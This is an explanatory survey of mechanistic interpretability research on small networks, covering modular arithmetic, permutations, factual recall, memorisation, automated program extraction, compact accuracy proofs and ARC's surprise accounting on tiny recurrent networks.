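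A neuron can use cosets to check whether a card from one given place ends up in another. The first rearrangement moves the card to place *m*, and the second moves the card in place *n* to the target. The card reaches the target only if *m* and *n* are the same. In Stander and colleagues' example, the neuron adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for the five possible values of *m* to −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for those of *n*, so the total is zero exactly when *m* and *n* match. Because ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 such checks for five cards, and together they identify the combined rearrangement.

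This account led to unusual predictions. If the network only has to detect whether a total is zero, it should work even better with an absolute value in place of ReLU. Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, and the average loss fell from about 0.000002 to less than a millionth of that. Reversing the signs of both inputs' contributions made no difference, as expected, while reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. Removing all neurons that did not follow any coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks.

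They then examined the evidence for matrix multiplication. They proved that the logits would show the same correlation with representations if the network were only counting how many cosets the right answer and a possible answer share. Apart from the representation made of 1 and −1, they found no sign that the network stored or multiplied matrices. In some cases, neurons based on the same kind of coset matched different representations in different training runs, so classifying them by representation would split one mechanism into two.

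Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed and that explains what each one saw. With four cards, for example, each rearrangement corresponds to a way of turning or reflecting a tetrahedron so that its four corners change places. A matrix describes the movement, and where the corners land shows where the cards go. Wu and colleagues found sets of points like these corners in the networks' weights. For five cards, there are five points, evenly spaced in four dimensions. The weights therefore contain traces of the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues saw, but the neurons respond to where particular points go, as Stander and colleagues saw.

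Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by writing programs that use them to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. The minimum must be valid even if the explanation is wrong, so a poor explanation leads to a useless guarantee such as "at least 0 per cent". For five cards, their own explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks, and the program ran three times faster than one that tries every input. The guarantee was below 95 per cent for the other networks, perhaps because the explanation is incomplete for them or because the program allowed too much for small deviations from it. They could not get useful guarantees from the earlier explanations alone.

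### Is there one algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method. They compare this to two programmers writing the same search procedure, one with a list and the other with a queue.

The method resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the number down to a coset, and only one number below 91 is in both cosets. Exact cosets wouldn't work for a prime modulus such as 59, which has no smaller factors, so McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles.

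On the circle for frequency 17, for instance, neighbouring numbers are 7 apart, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 more than a multiple of 59. The neighbours of 8 are 1 and 15. On the circle for frequency 3, neighbours are 20 apart, so those of 8 are 47 and 28. If one group of neurons indicates that the answer is near 8 on the first circle, and another indicates the same on the second, 8 is the only number in both neighbourhoods.

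McCracken and colleagues proved that if the neurons are simple waves, a number of frequencies that grows with the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the rest. They trained networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, on many moduli, and the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically. Replacing first-layer neurons with fitted waves mostly left accuracy unchanged, although later layers in transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

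McCracken and colleagues' claim is convincing at its own level of description, but it leaves out what separates the Clock from the Pizza. Knowing that a network combines approximate cosets doesn't tell us whether it will have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. They say they don't know why adding a layer or making the input weights trainable reduces the number of frequencies a network uses from about half the modulus to only a few, or how many neurons each frequency needs. They see Stander and colleagues' cosets as evidence that the same idea covers other groups, but they did not test the many groups between modular addition and permutations.

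### Tiny networks with thousands of explanations

So far, the competing explanations were ones that researchers happened to think of. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for every explanation of a certain form. Their first network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough to list all its circuits. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "*a* or *b*, and not both" or "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*".

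Méloux and colleagues tried both usual ways of finding an explanation. In the first, the investigator looks for a circuit that gives the right answers on its own, then works out what each neuron in it does. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret each one as a set of logical operations, or about 45,500 explanations altogether. In the second, the investigator starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. The investigator then copies those neurons' values from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms this way, and both passed perfectly, in 159 different placements.

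As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had only one placement of one algorithm, and none had only one interpreted circuit.

These numbers are partly due to the simplicity of the task. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, and many explanations can fit four cases. Networks that had to learn several logical operations at once had fewer explanations for each, at least up to four operations. The test for circuits was also weaker than the one Wang and colleagues used for GPT-2 small, since it allowed circuits to include unnecessary parts. Méloux and colleagues reply that choosing the simplest explanation would not have left just one in their experiments,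 and that it seems arbitrary to reject a very different explanation because it has one more neuron. They also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't limited to XOR. It is hard to guess whether the problem gets better or worse in a language model, which is much larger but also has much more to do.

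If the goal is to predict what a network does on inputs like those already tested, it is reasonable to accept any explanation that predicts correctly, whether or not it is the true one. Méloux and colleagues take seriously the general view that prediction is enough, and point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This view is less useful for predicting what will happen when part of the network changes, because different explanations may then give different answers.

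Networks trained on the same task can also differ from one another. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, trained to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 were always right. By the paper's measure, the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks may still use the same method, since two networks can spread one step over different numbers of units, but a circuit diagram of one wouldn't fit all the others.

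### Looking at one part at a time

Knowing an algorithm can also mislead researchers about what a single component should look like. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets, in which "[()]" is correct and "([)]" is not. The textbook program keeps a list of open brackets and removes the last one when its closing bracket arrives. One would therefore expect an attention head in a transformer to attend to the last bracket that is still open, and earlier researchers had seen heads that do this.

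Wen and colleagues worked out what a two-layer transformer needs to predict brackets perfectly, assuming that its first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. A pair that has already closed has no effect on what may come next, so adding one to the sequence shouldn't change the prediction. The contributions of the opening and closing bracket must therefore cancel in the second layer. Wen and colleagues also proved that this requirement is sufficient under some further technical conditions. Many different attention patterns can meet it. A head can even spread its attention evenly over the whole sequence, as long as the pairs cancel and the later layers can decode the result.

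Trained networks with an accuracy of at least 97 per cent had very different attention patterns, and most did not look like the textbook program. Someone who examined only these patterns might conclude that the networks hadn't learned the structure of brackets. The balance between matching pairs was more informative. Networks with better balance did better on new sequences, and training that rewarded balance helped them with longer ones. Wen and colleagues criticise methods that inspect one head or weight matrix on its own, and say their criticism doesn't contradict work on whole circuits.

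### What simple tasks still offer

Researchers could discover these mistakes and ambiguities because the tasks were simple. Zhong and colleagues could write the Clock and the Pizza as formulas that differ by one factor, so they knew they could distinguish the two by comparing pairs with different values of *a* − *b*. Stander and colleagues could work out what their account implied for a network with a different non-linear function and test that implication. For a sentence about Mary and John, nobody can list every method a network might use to choose a name, let alone write down the exact logits each would produce.

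Even so, researchers can only compare explanations that someone has thought of. Stander and colleagues could test every input to a small network and draw on well-developed mathematics, and they still found the project difficult and the result surprising. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for each part it leaves out. Researchers can at least try this on a network with a handful of neurons.

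## What happens when the task has no short algorithm?

The full table of answers for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers, so it takes about 6.8 bits to write down (log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82), and the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. The expression `(a + b) % 113` generates the same table in 13 characters, or 104 bits. The length of the shortest program that generates some data is called the data's description length.

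Suppose someone fills a table of the same size with random numbers from 0 to 112. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the table will generate it, because each program generates only one table, and there are far fewer short programs than tables. Fewer than one table in 500,000 can be generated by a program even 20 bits shorter than the table.

A network can still memorise a random table if it has enough weights. Liu (2026) found in *Memory 2* that the capacity of a small MLP grows in proportion to its number of weights, at about 2.4 bits per weight. The companion post *Memory 1* cites an estimate of 3.6 bits for GPT-style language models. At those rates, storing the random table would take between 24,000 and 36,000 weights.

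This limits how short an explanation of such a network can be. An explanation that let someone work out all the network's answers would also describe the table, so it couldn't be much shorter than 87,000 bits. The explanation of the modular-addition network can be short only because its table has a short description.

A long explanation can still be easy to understand. A telephone directory, for example, has many entries, but anyone can say how it works. A network could in principle have one neuron for every pair of inputs, each raising the logit of that pair's stored answer. Its explanation would be a simple procedure plus a long list. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks store tables this neatly.

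*Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025), by the blogger Boris the Brave, describes a small network trained on every entry of a random table. The network receives two tokens, adds their lists of numbers together, passes the sum through an MLP layer and outputs 0 or 1. The set-up resembles modular addition in that the network is small and its inputs can all be listed, but no rule determines the answers. Boris the Brave's best hand-built solutions stored less than the trained network did, and the blogger admitted, "I cannot explain exactly how it works". One person's failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that a small network and a complete list of inputs are not enough to make reverse-engineering easy.

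### Looking up an athlete's sport

Factual recall is the main example of a task without a rule in language models. A model can't work out from the name "Michael Jordan" that he plays basketball, so it has to have learned that fact. The task still suits templates well, because a script can swap any athlete's name into "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the answer is a single token, and the other sports provide natural wrong answers.

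In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how such a fact reaches the position where the model answers. They interfered with attention between positions and found that information from the relation ("plays the sport of") arrives before information from the subject (the name). This shows where the information travels, but not how the model finds the fact.

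Nanda, Rajamanoharan, Kramár and Shah of Google DeepMind tried to answer this question in *Fact Finding* (2023) by studying how Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. Using ablations, they narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons. Early attention heads bring the first name to the position of the surname, the five layers receive the sum of the two names' representations, and a linear readout of the result gives the sport. This reduced model gave the correct sport for 86 per cent of the names in a filtered set.

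An athlete's sport depends on the combination of first and last name. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but someone named Michael Duncan might not have. One neuron can detect a combination by adding 1 for "Michael" and 1 for "Jordan", subtracting 1, and setting negative totals to zero. It is then active only when both names are present.

The first hypothesis, single-step detokenization, was that many neurons do this independently, and that each of them supplies everything the model knows about the athletes it detects. The Google DeepMind team tested three predictions that follow from it:

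- The five layers should not depend on one another. In fact, cutting the connections between them made the model noticeably worse, especially the connections from the first of the five.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts had almost no correlation, except for the years of his NBA draft and of an Olympic Games.
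- The neurons that directly affect the answer should combine the names themselves. Most of the combining had already happened before their non-linear step.

For the third test, the team took a neuron's average activation when both names are present, subtracted the averages for each name alone, and added the average when neither is present. A neuron that adds the names scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, while one that detects the combination scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The median neuron's own non-linear step accounted for only about 23 per cent of this score. The team were wary of relying on such a complicated measurement, but the other two tests support the same conclusion.

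Under the second hypothesis, hash and lookup, early layers scramble each full name into a pattern unrelated to the patterns for other names, and later layers match these patterns to sports. Scrambling would help because simply adding first and last names together causes confusion. The inputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan add up to the same total as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. So if a neuron that only adds up its inputs and applies a threshold at zero is active for the first two names, it must also be active for at least one of the other two.

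The strict version of the hypothesis, in which the early layers only scramble names, is false. Known names produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones, and a simple classifier trained on the activations got gradually better at predicting the sport from layer to layer, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. Pure scrambling would produce neither result. The MLP layers did break up the sums, removing about 60 to 70 per cent of the additive structure from their outputs. A looser version of the hypothesis, in which the early layers mostly scramble names but also store some facts, fits these results but proved very hard to test.

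The team did find one neuron that responded fairly clearly to baseball players. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it was more active for the baseball player about 89 per cent of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, lowering the typical probability of the right answer from roughly 85 to 75 per cent. But the neuron partly strengthened information already present in the output of earlier layers, and it also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

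### Why the explanation stopped above the neurons

The Google DeepMind team then considered whether there had been anything more to find. In a circuit explanation, the intermediate steps represent something useful, such as the sum of two angles. Useful steps usually depend on properties that many inputs share. In pure memorisation, no shared property helps predict the answer, because if one did, the network could generalise from it. For instance, many athletes are called George, but you can't tell from the name which sport they play.

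A list of a neuron's activations for every athlete, perhaps 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, still describes that neuron exactly. The network's output is then a sum of such lists. This works for any network with a finite set of inputs, including one that recognises images. But in an image network, a neuron's activation might be high for every picture with a vertical edge on the left, and "detects a vertical edge" is a much better description than the list. The team argue that pure memorisation has no better description than the list.

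The argument is persuasive about intermediate steps, but it doesn't rule out an orderly method of storage. The team suggest that each neuron might be a weak predictor and that the network might add up many independent predictions. They stopped pursuing this idea because for every hypothesis they ruled out, there were several similar ones they hadn't. Their data also couldn't narrow the possibilities much, because the sports of 1,500 athletes amount to at most 2,400 bits, and there were more than 30 neurons for every athlete.

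The task wasn't pure memorisation either, since a classifier given only a surname could guess the sport somewhat better than chance, perhaps because names reflect where people come from. The team compare such cases to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorised. An investigator can look for the rule of thumb inside the network and needs a table only for the exceptions. Most knowledge in a language model probably combines rules of thumb with exceptions, so the argument about pure memorisation applies to only part of it.

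The team advised treating the lookup layers as a black box and studying the facts that come out of them. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) did something similar for prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". It found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to give the right answer the highest score. For the Colosseum, one mechanism might raise the scores of everything associated with the building and another might raise the scores of countries, so "Italy" gets a boost from both.

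Other researchers have studied the lookup by building layers that store facts and comparing them with trained ones. Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025) contrasts this approach with the "forensic" study of existing models. A related paper, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), presents a design whose capacity grows with its number of weights at the same rate as in trained layers. It also describes a trade-off between how many facts a layer can hold and how easily the rest of a transformer can use them. It reports changing the stored facts in one-layer transformers by replacing the whole MLP layer.

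The construction in Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) needs a number of weights proportional to F log F to store F facts, which is the best possible growth rate when the inputs point evenly in all directions. It is still six to ten times less efficient than training. These constructions show that a layer can store a random table by a method people understand, but not that trained layers use that method. The remaining gap suggests that trained layers do something more efficient.

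Researchers may also be able to find memorised material without understanding how the network retrieves it. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes one way to do this. Curvature means how sharply the loss over a whole dataset rises when the weights move in a given direction. A change that damages one memorised passage affects few examples, so the loss stays nearly flat, whereas a change to a mechanism the network uses for many examples raises it steeply. Goodfire uses this difference to suppress memorised content.

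### Short formulas without a known method

Random tables have no short rule. The formula a² + ab + b² is short, but an investigator can't tell from it how a network might calculate the result. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on this and other formulas modulo 97, usually with 30 per cent of the possible pairs.

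The networks for addition used a few frequencies, as in Nanda and colleagues' work. The networks for multiplication used all the frequencies about equally, and Furuta and colleagues did not try to write out a complete algorithm for them. But a standard method turns this multiplication into addition. Every number from 1 to 96 is the remainder of some power of 5 on division by 97. For example, 25 is 5² and 43 is the remainder of 5⁴, so their product has the same remainder as 5⁶, which is 8. A network could therefore multiply numbers by adding their exponents through rotation. A matching pair of waves in the exponents, rewritten as waves in the numbers themselves, contains every frequency in equal amounts, so a network using this method would look untidy to an investigator who didn't order the numbers by exponent. Furuta and colleagues saw the pattern this method would produce, though that doesn't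 prove their networks used it.

Some polynomials were much harder to learn than others. The networks learned (a + b)² and (a + b)³ from 30 per cent of the pairs, but needed 80 per cent for a² + ab + b² and 90 per cent for a³ + ab. Furuta and colleagues conclude that networks generalise easily when a polynomial factors into sums or differences of *a* and *b*. They call a² + ab + b² non-factorisable, but it factors modulo 97 as (a − 35b)(a − 61b). The networks needed half of all pairs to learn even 2a + b, a simpler expression of the same kind as these factors. So a short method exists for a² + ab + b², and the difficulty may be that training rarely finds it.

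A network learned a² + ab + b² more easily when it also learned a² + b² and (a + b)². Furuta and colleagues take this as a sign that the three tasks need similar representations. This is plausible because a² + ab + b² is half the sum of the other two.

Without an algorithm to check, Furuta and colleagues summarise each network with two numbers:

- *Fourier Frequency Density* is the share of waves that are more than half as strong as the strongest one. A low value means that a few frequencies dominate.
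- *Fourier Coefficient Ratio* compares the cosine and sine parts of each frequency by dividing the smaller by the larger, and then averages the results. A low value means that one part is usually much stronger than the other.

During training on addition, the first number fell and the second stayed high. For multiplication it was the other way round. For ab + b, which involves both operations, both numbers fell. For a² + ab + b², when the network trained on 30 per cent of the pairs, the density did not change and the network never generalised.

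These numbers help researchers tell when a network has found some regular method, and roughly which family the method belongs to. But two networks with the same values could work differently, and researchers can't calculate a logit from the values, whereas they can from the formula for modular addition. Furuta and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be able to derive exact algorithms except in a few cases.

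### Extracting programs automatically

An investigator who doesn't know the algorithm could also have a computer search for it. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS (Mechanistic-Interpretability-based Program Synthesis), a system that turns trained recurrent networks into Python programs. These networks carry a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from each item in a list to the next.

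MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing the network's behaviour, and looks for whole numbers or bits in the hidden states. If a hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. This turns the network into a set of tables that give the next state and the output for each state and input, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables.

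In the network for binary addition, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of the current answer digit and the carry bit. The resulting program adds numbers column by column, as taught in school, although nobody had given MIPS that method.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, and it solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. The 62 tasks were favourable because Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. Even so, many of the tasks MIPS failed look no harder than the ones it solved.

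| MIPS solved | MIPS did not solve |
|---|---|
| Addition in base 2 | Addition in bases 3 to 7 |
| Running sum modulo 3 | Running sums modulo 4 to 8 |
| Whether the last three bits contain an odd number of 1s | The same for the last four bits |
| Absolute value of the difference between two numbers | Difference between their absolute values |
| Sum of the last seven numbers | Largest number so far |

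All the rules in the right-hand column are short, so description length can't explain why MIPS failed. Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes, both in how the networks represent information. In some networks, the hidden states are almost whole numbers, but noise or non-linearity puts a few wrong entries in the tables. A person could look at such a table and guess the formula, but MIPS needs one that fits every entry. In the tasks that involve finding the most frequent number, the networks use quantities that vary continuously, so MIPS has no discrete states to find. Michaud and colleagues say that many of the failures were narrow and that better training or rounding might fix them.

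Huang and colleagues' method for extracting RASP programs similarly depended on the trained network. It failed on tasks where no network could handle longer inputs, even when a person could easily write the program.

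## What can be checked when the network and its inputs are small?

MIPS could turn recurrent networks into tables only because they had few states to list. Similarly, an investigator can run the modular-addition network on every possible pair of numbers and measure its accuracy exactly instead of estimating it from a sample. A person can read every weight in a network that has ten of them, or even a few hundred. Training a small network also takes little enough compute to repeat many times, which is how Stander and colleagues could test their account on 128 networks. Sometimes researchers can even prove that a network's accuracy is above a certain level.

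The number of possible inputs grows quickly as sequences get longer, though. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, sequences of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. With ten numbers there are more than 10¹⁸, which is too many to run. If the inputs can be any real numbers, even a network that reads only two has infinitely many possible inputs. In these cases an investigator has to reason about large groups of inputs at once, and knowing how the network works helps with that.

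### Proving that a network is accurate

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of how a network works to prove how accurate it is without running it on every input. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible sequences.

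The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so in the sequence 12, 40, 7, 38, the number 40 receives about 12 times as much attention as 38, and its logit is the highest. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and accuracy stayed the same when Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention that depends on position.

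As in Wu and colleagues' proofs for permutation networks, a program calculates a minimum accuracy from the network's weights, and this minimum is valid even if the explanation is wrong. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The longest proof runs the network on all 17 million sequences. A much shorter one relies on the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If the network is right on 5, 20, 5, 12 and on 9, 20, 9, 12, and on a few similar sequences, it must also be right on 5, 20, 9, 12. So it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). The proof also assumes the least favourable order, which weakens the result only slightly because the networks mostly ignore order.

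Gross and colleagues shortened the proof further by using more of the mechanism. Numbers well below the largest receive little attention, so the program can treat them as a group and assume the worst case for what the head copies from them.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
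| Also group the small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they combine worst cases. Suppose two contributions to a logit both depend on the largest number in the sequence. Taking the worst value of each separately may combine a value that only occurs when the largest number is 20 with one that only occurs when it is 50. Gross and colleagues avoided most of this mismatch, and doubled the guarantee, by splitting one contribution into an average and a small remainder and keeping the average together with the other contribution.

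The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. But most of that reduction in length comes from general facts about attention and from the fact that order doesn't matter. The detailed account of how attention grows with size shortened the proof by only a further factor of 16 and lowered the guarantee by another 25 points.

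The guarantee weakened because a proof has to allow for the worst case in everything it leaves unexplained. In effect, it ablates the unexplained parts by setting them to their most harmful possible values instead of their averages. In these networks, the table of attention scores is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 600 times stronger than the next, so reducing the whole table to that pattern causes little error. But the table is a product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst possible combination of the small errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

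They also found no way to shorten the part of the proof about copying, although they knew that the head copies. Still, the guarantees partly reflected the quality of the explanation. Proofs that treated attention as depending only on size tended to give higher minimums for networks where this was closer to true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a general way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should allow a short proof with a high minimum.

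### Estimates in place of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, doubts that proofs will ever be practical for large networks. ARC argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that proving the absence of a pattern is often too hard. The digits of π look random, and anyone would guess that a tenth of them are zeros, but nobody has proved it. ARC wants to make the same kind of guess about networks, by assuming that a network's parts don't interact in any special way until someone points out that they do, and then revising the estimate. For one of Gross and colleagues' networks, an estimate of this kind came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved minimums did.

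A guess can be wrong, so ARC needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. One of its two standards, surprise accounting, measures how surprising the network's behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation. It counts surprise in bits, where 1 bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

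The surprise of an explanation is the number of things in it that could easily have been different. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as correctly calling 256 coin tosses in a row.

| What the investigator has noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
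|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half has an OR as its counterpart in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate gives TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so if the last gate is an OR, each TRUE carries only log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, of surprise. The pattern of NOT gates hardly lowers the total by itself, but combined with the last observation, it shows that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers, so one of them must be TRUE. ARC had built the circuit this way, so it could be confident that there was no better explanation.

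The number of bits depends on the possible alternatives. Noticing the OR counts as one bit only if the alternative was an AND and both were equally likely, and for a real network the alternatives are less obvious. But the standard is clear about memorised facts. A lookup table is good enough if no other explanation of the network has a lower total.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the amount of selection that produced the network, both measured in bits. If only one in a million random settings of the weights would perform as well as the trained network, training has supplied about 20 bits of selection. An explanation with a total surprise of 20 bits would then meet ARC's criterion.

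The other standard is error for a given amount of compute. The investigator estimates the network's accuracy from its weights, then compares the error with that of using the same compute to run the network on random inputs. For a network with accuracy *p*, the expected squared error from *N* random inputs is p(1 − p)/N. If the accuracy is 95.3 per cent, 10,000 inputs typically give an error of about 0.2 percentage points, so it is hard to do better than sampling.

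The investigator may run the network on some inputs, but may not assume that the rest are similar. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network that outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tried. Sampling would suggest that the network always outputs 1, but a deductive estimate can count only those 100 cases until someone finds a reason for them. ARC conjectures that deduction can always do at least as well as sampling, given a suitable explanation that is no longer than roughly the network's weights.

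ARC is interested in this because sampling works badly for rare events. Suppose a network does something harmful only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The harm then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see it once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million inputs in total.

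### A network with ten weights

In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny recurrent networks and transformers for others to try to explain. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and are all trained on algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent most of its effort on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The inputs are real numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, so nobody can list them all.

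Such a network updates its hidden state *h* after each number *x*:

```
h_0     = 0
h_(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t)
logits  = W_oh h_n
```

W_hi, W_hh and W_oh are the three tables of weights, and *n* is the sequence length. There is one logit per position.

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes in detail takes two numbers as input and has two hidden neurons and 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 weights. Its task is to identify the second-largest number, which here is the smaller of the two. It gets this wrong about once in 13,000 times.

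ARC also built a perfect version by hand, which is easier to follow because all its weights are 1 or −1. After the first number, its neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After the second, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The logits are then x₁ − x₀ for the first position and x₀ − x₁ for the second. For the inputs 3 and 5, the neurons go from (3, 0) to (2, 0) and the logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly chooses the first position.

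The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes differ. Because each ReLU is either passing its input on or giving zero, the network's behaviour is linear within certain regions. Picture every pair of inputs as a point in a plane. Rays from the origin divide the plane into six regions, and in each one the second position's logit minus the first position's is

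Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that differ from region to region. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

In four of the regions, a₀ and a₁ don't have to be equal. In one of these, both numbers are positive and x₁ is much larger than x₀. There a₁ is also larger than a₀, so a₁x₁ is larger than a₀x₀ and Δ is negative, as it should be. Similar arguments cover the other three. The last two regions are wedges around the line x₀ = x₁, where the two numbers may be almost equal. The network is reliable there only if a₀ and a₁ are almost equal too. In the trained network, they agree to about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

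Within the wedges, the network changes its answer along the line a₀x₀ = a₁x₁ instead of x₀ = x₁, so it is wrong about the pairs in the two slivers between these lines. The slivers have a combined angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. The normal distribution is the same in every direction, so the error rate is this angle divided by a full turn, or 1/(2π × 2,048), which is about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. The calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to be as accurate.

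For the surprise of the explanation, ARC counts everything it had to look up in the weights:

- 10 bits for the signs of the weights
- 4 bits for whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four outer regions
- 22 bits for the near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the two wedges, at 11 bits each.

The total is 40 bits, and the explanation leaves almost no surprise. The total may be slightly too high, because the ratio of a₀ to a₁ in each outer region is the size of one of the weights in W_hh, so the third item seems to follow from the second. ARC can't measure exactly how much selection training supplied, but 40 bits is plausible, because the network could hardly be this accurate unless training had made the coefficients in the wedges almost equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable saying that it fully understands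 this network.

### From 32 weights to 432

The number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so checking them one at a time soon becomes impractical. For long sequences, listing the regions would take more bits than writing down the weights and more computation than sampling.

The next network reads three numbers, has four hidden neurons and 32 weights, and is 98.5 per cent accurate. ARC could still analyse it by regions because its weights are approximately symmetric. If two parts of a network are near mirror images, a calculation for one is approximately right for the other, so there are fewer regions to calculate and fewer coincidences to count. ARC made two estimates of the accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computing. They roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure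 than for the smaller one. It used what it had learned to build a version with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

The third network reads ten numbers and has 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights. Its accuracy is 95.3 per cent. It has far too many regions for this approach, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable meaning. After adjusting the neurons' scale, ARC found five that hold approximately the following quantities. The example shows their values after the network has read 3, 5 and 4.

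| Neuron | What it holds | After 3, 5, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 5 |
| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds all earlier ones | 0 |
| 7 | The largest number so far, minus the latest | 1 |
| 6 | The same as neuron 7, but leaving out the second-latest number | 0 |
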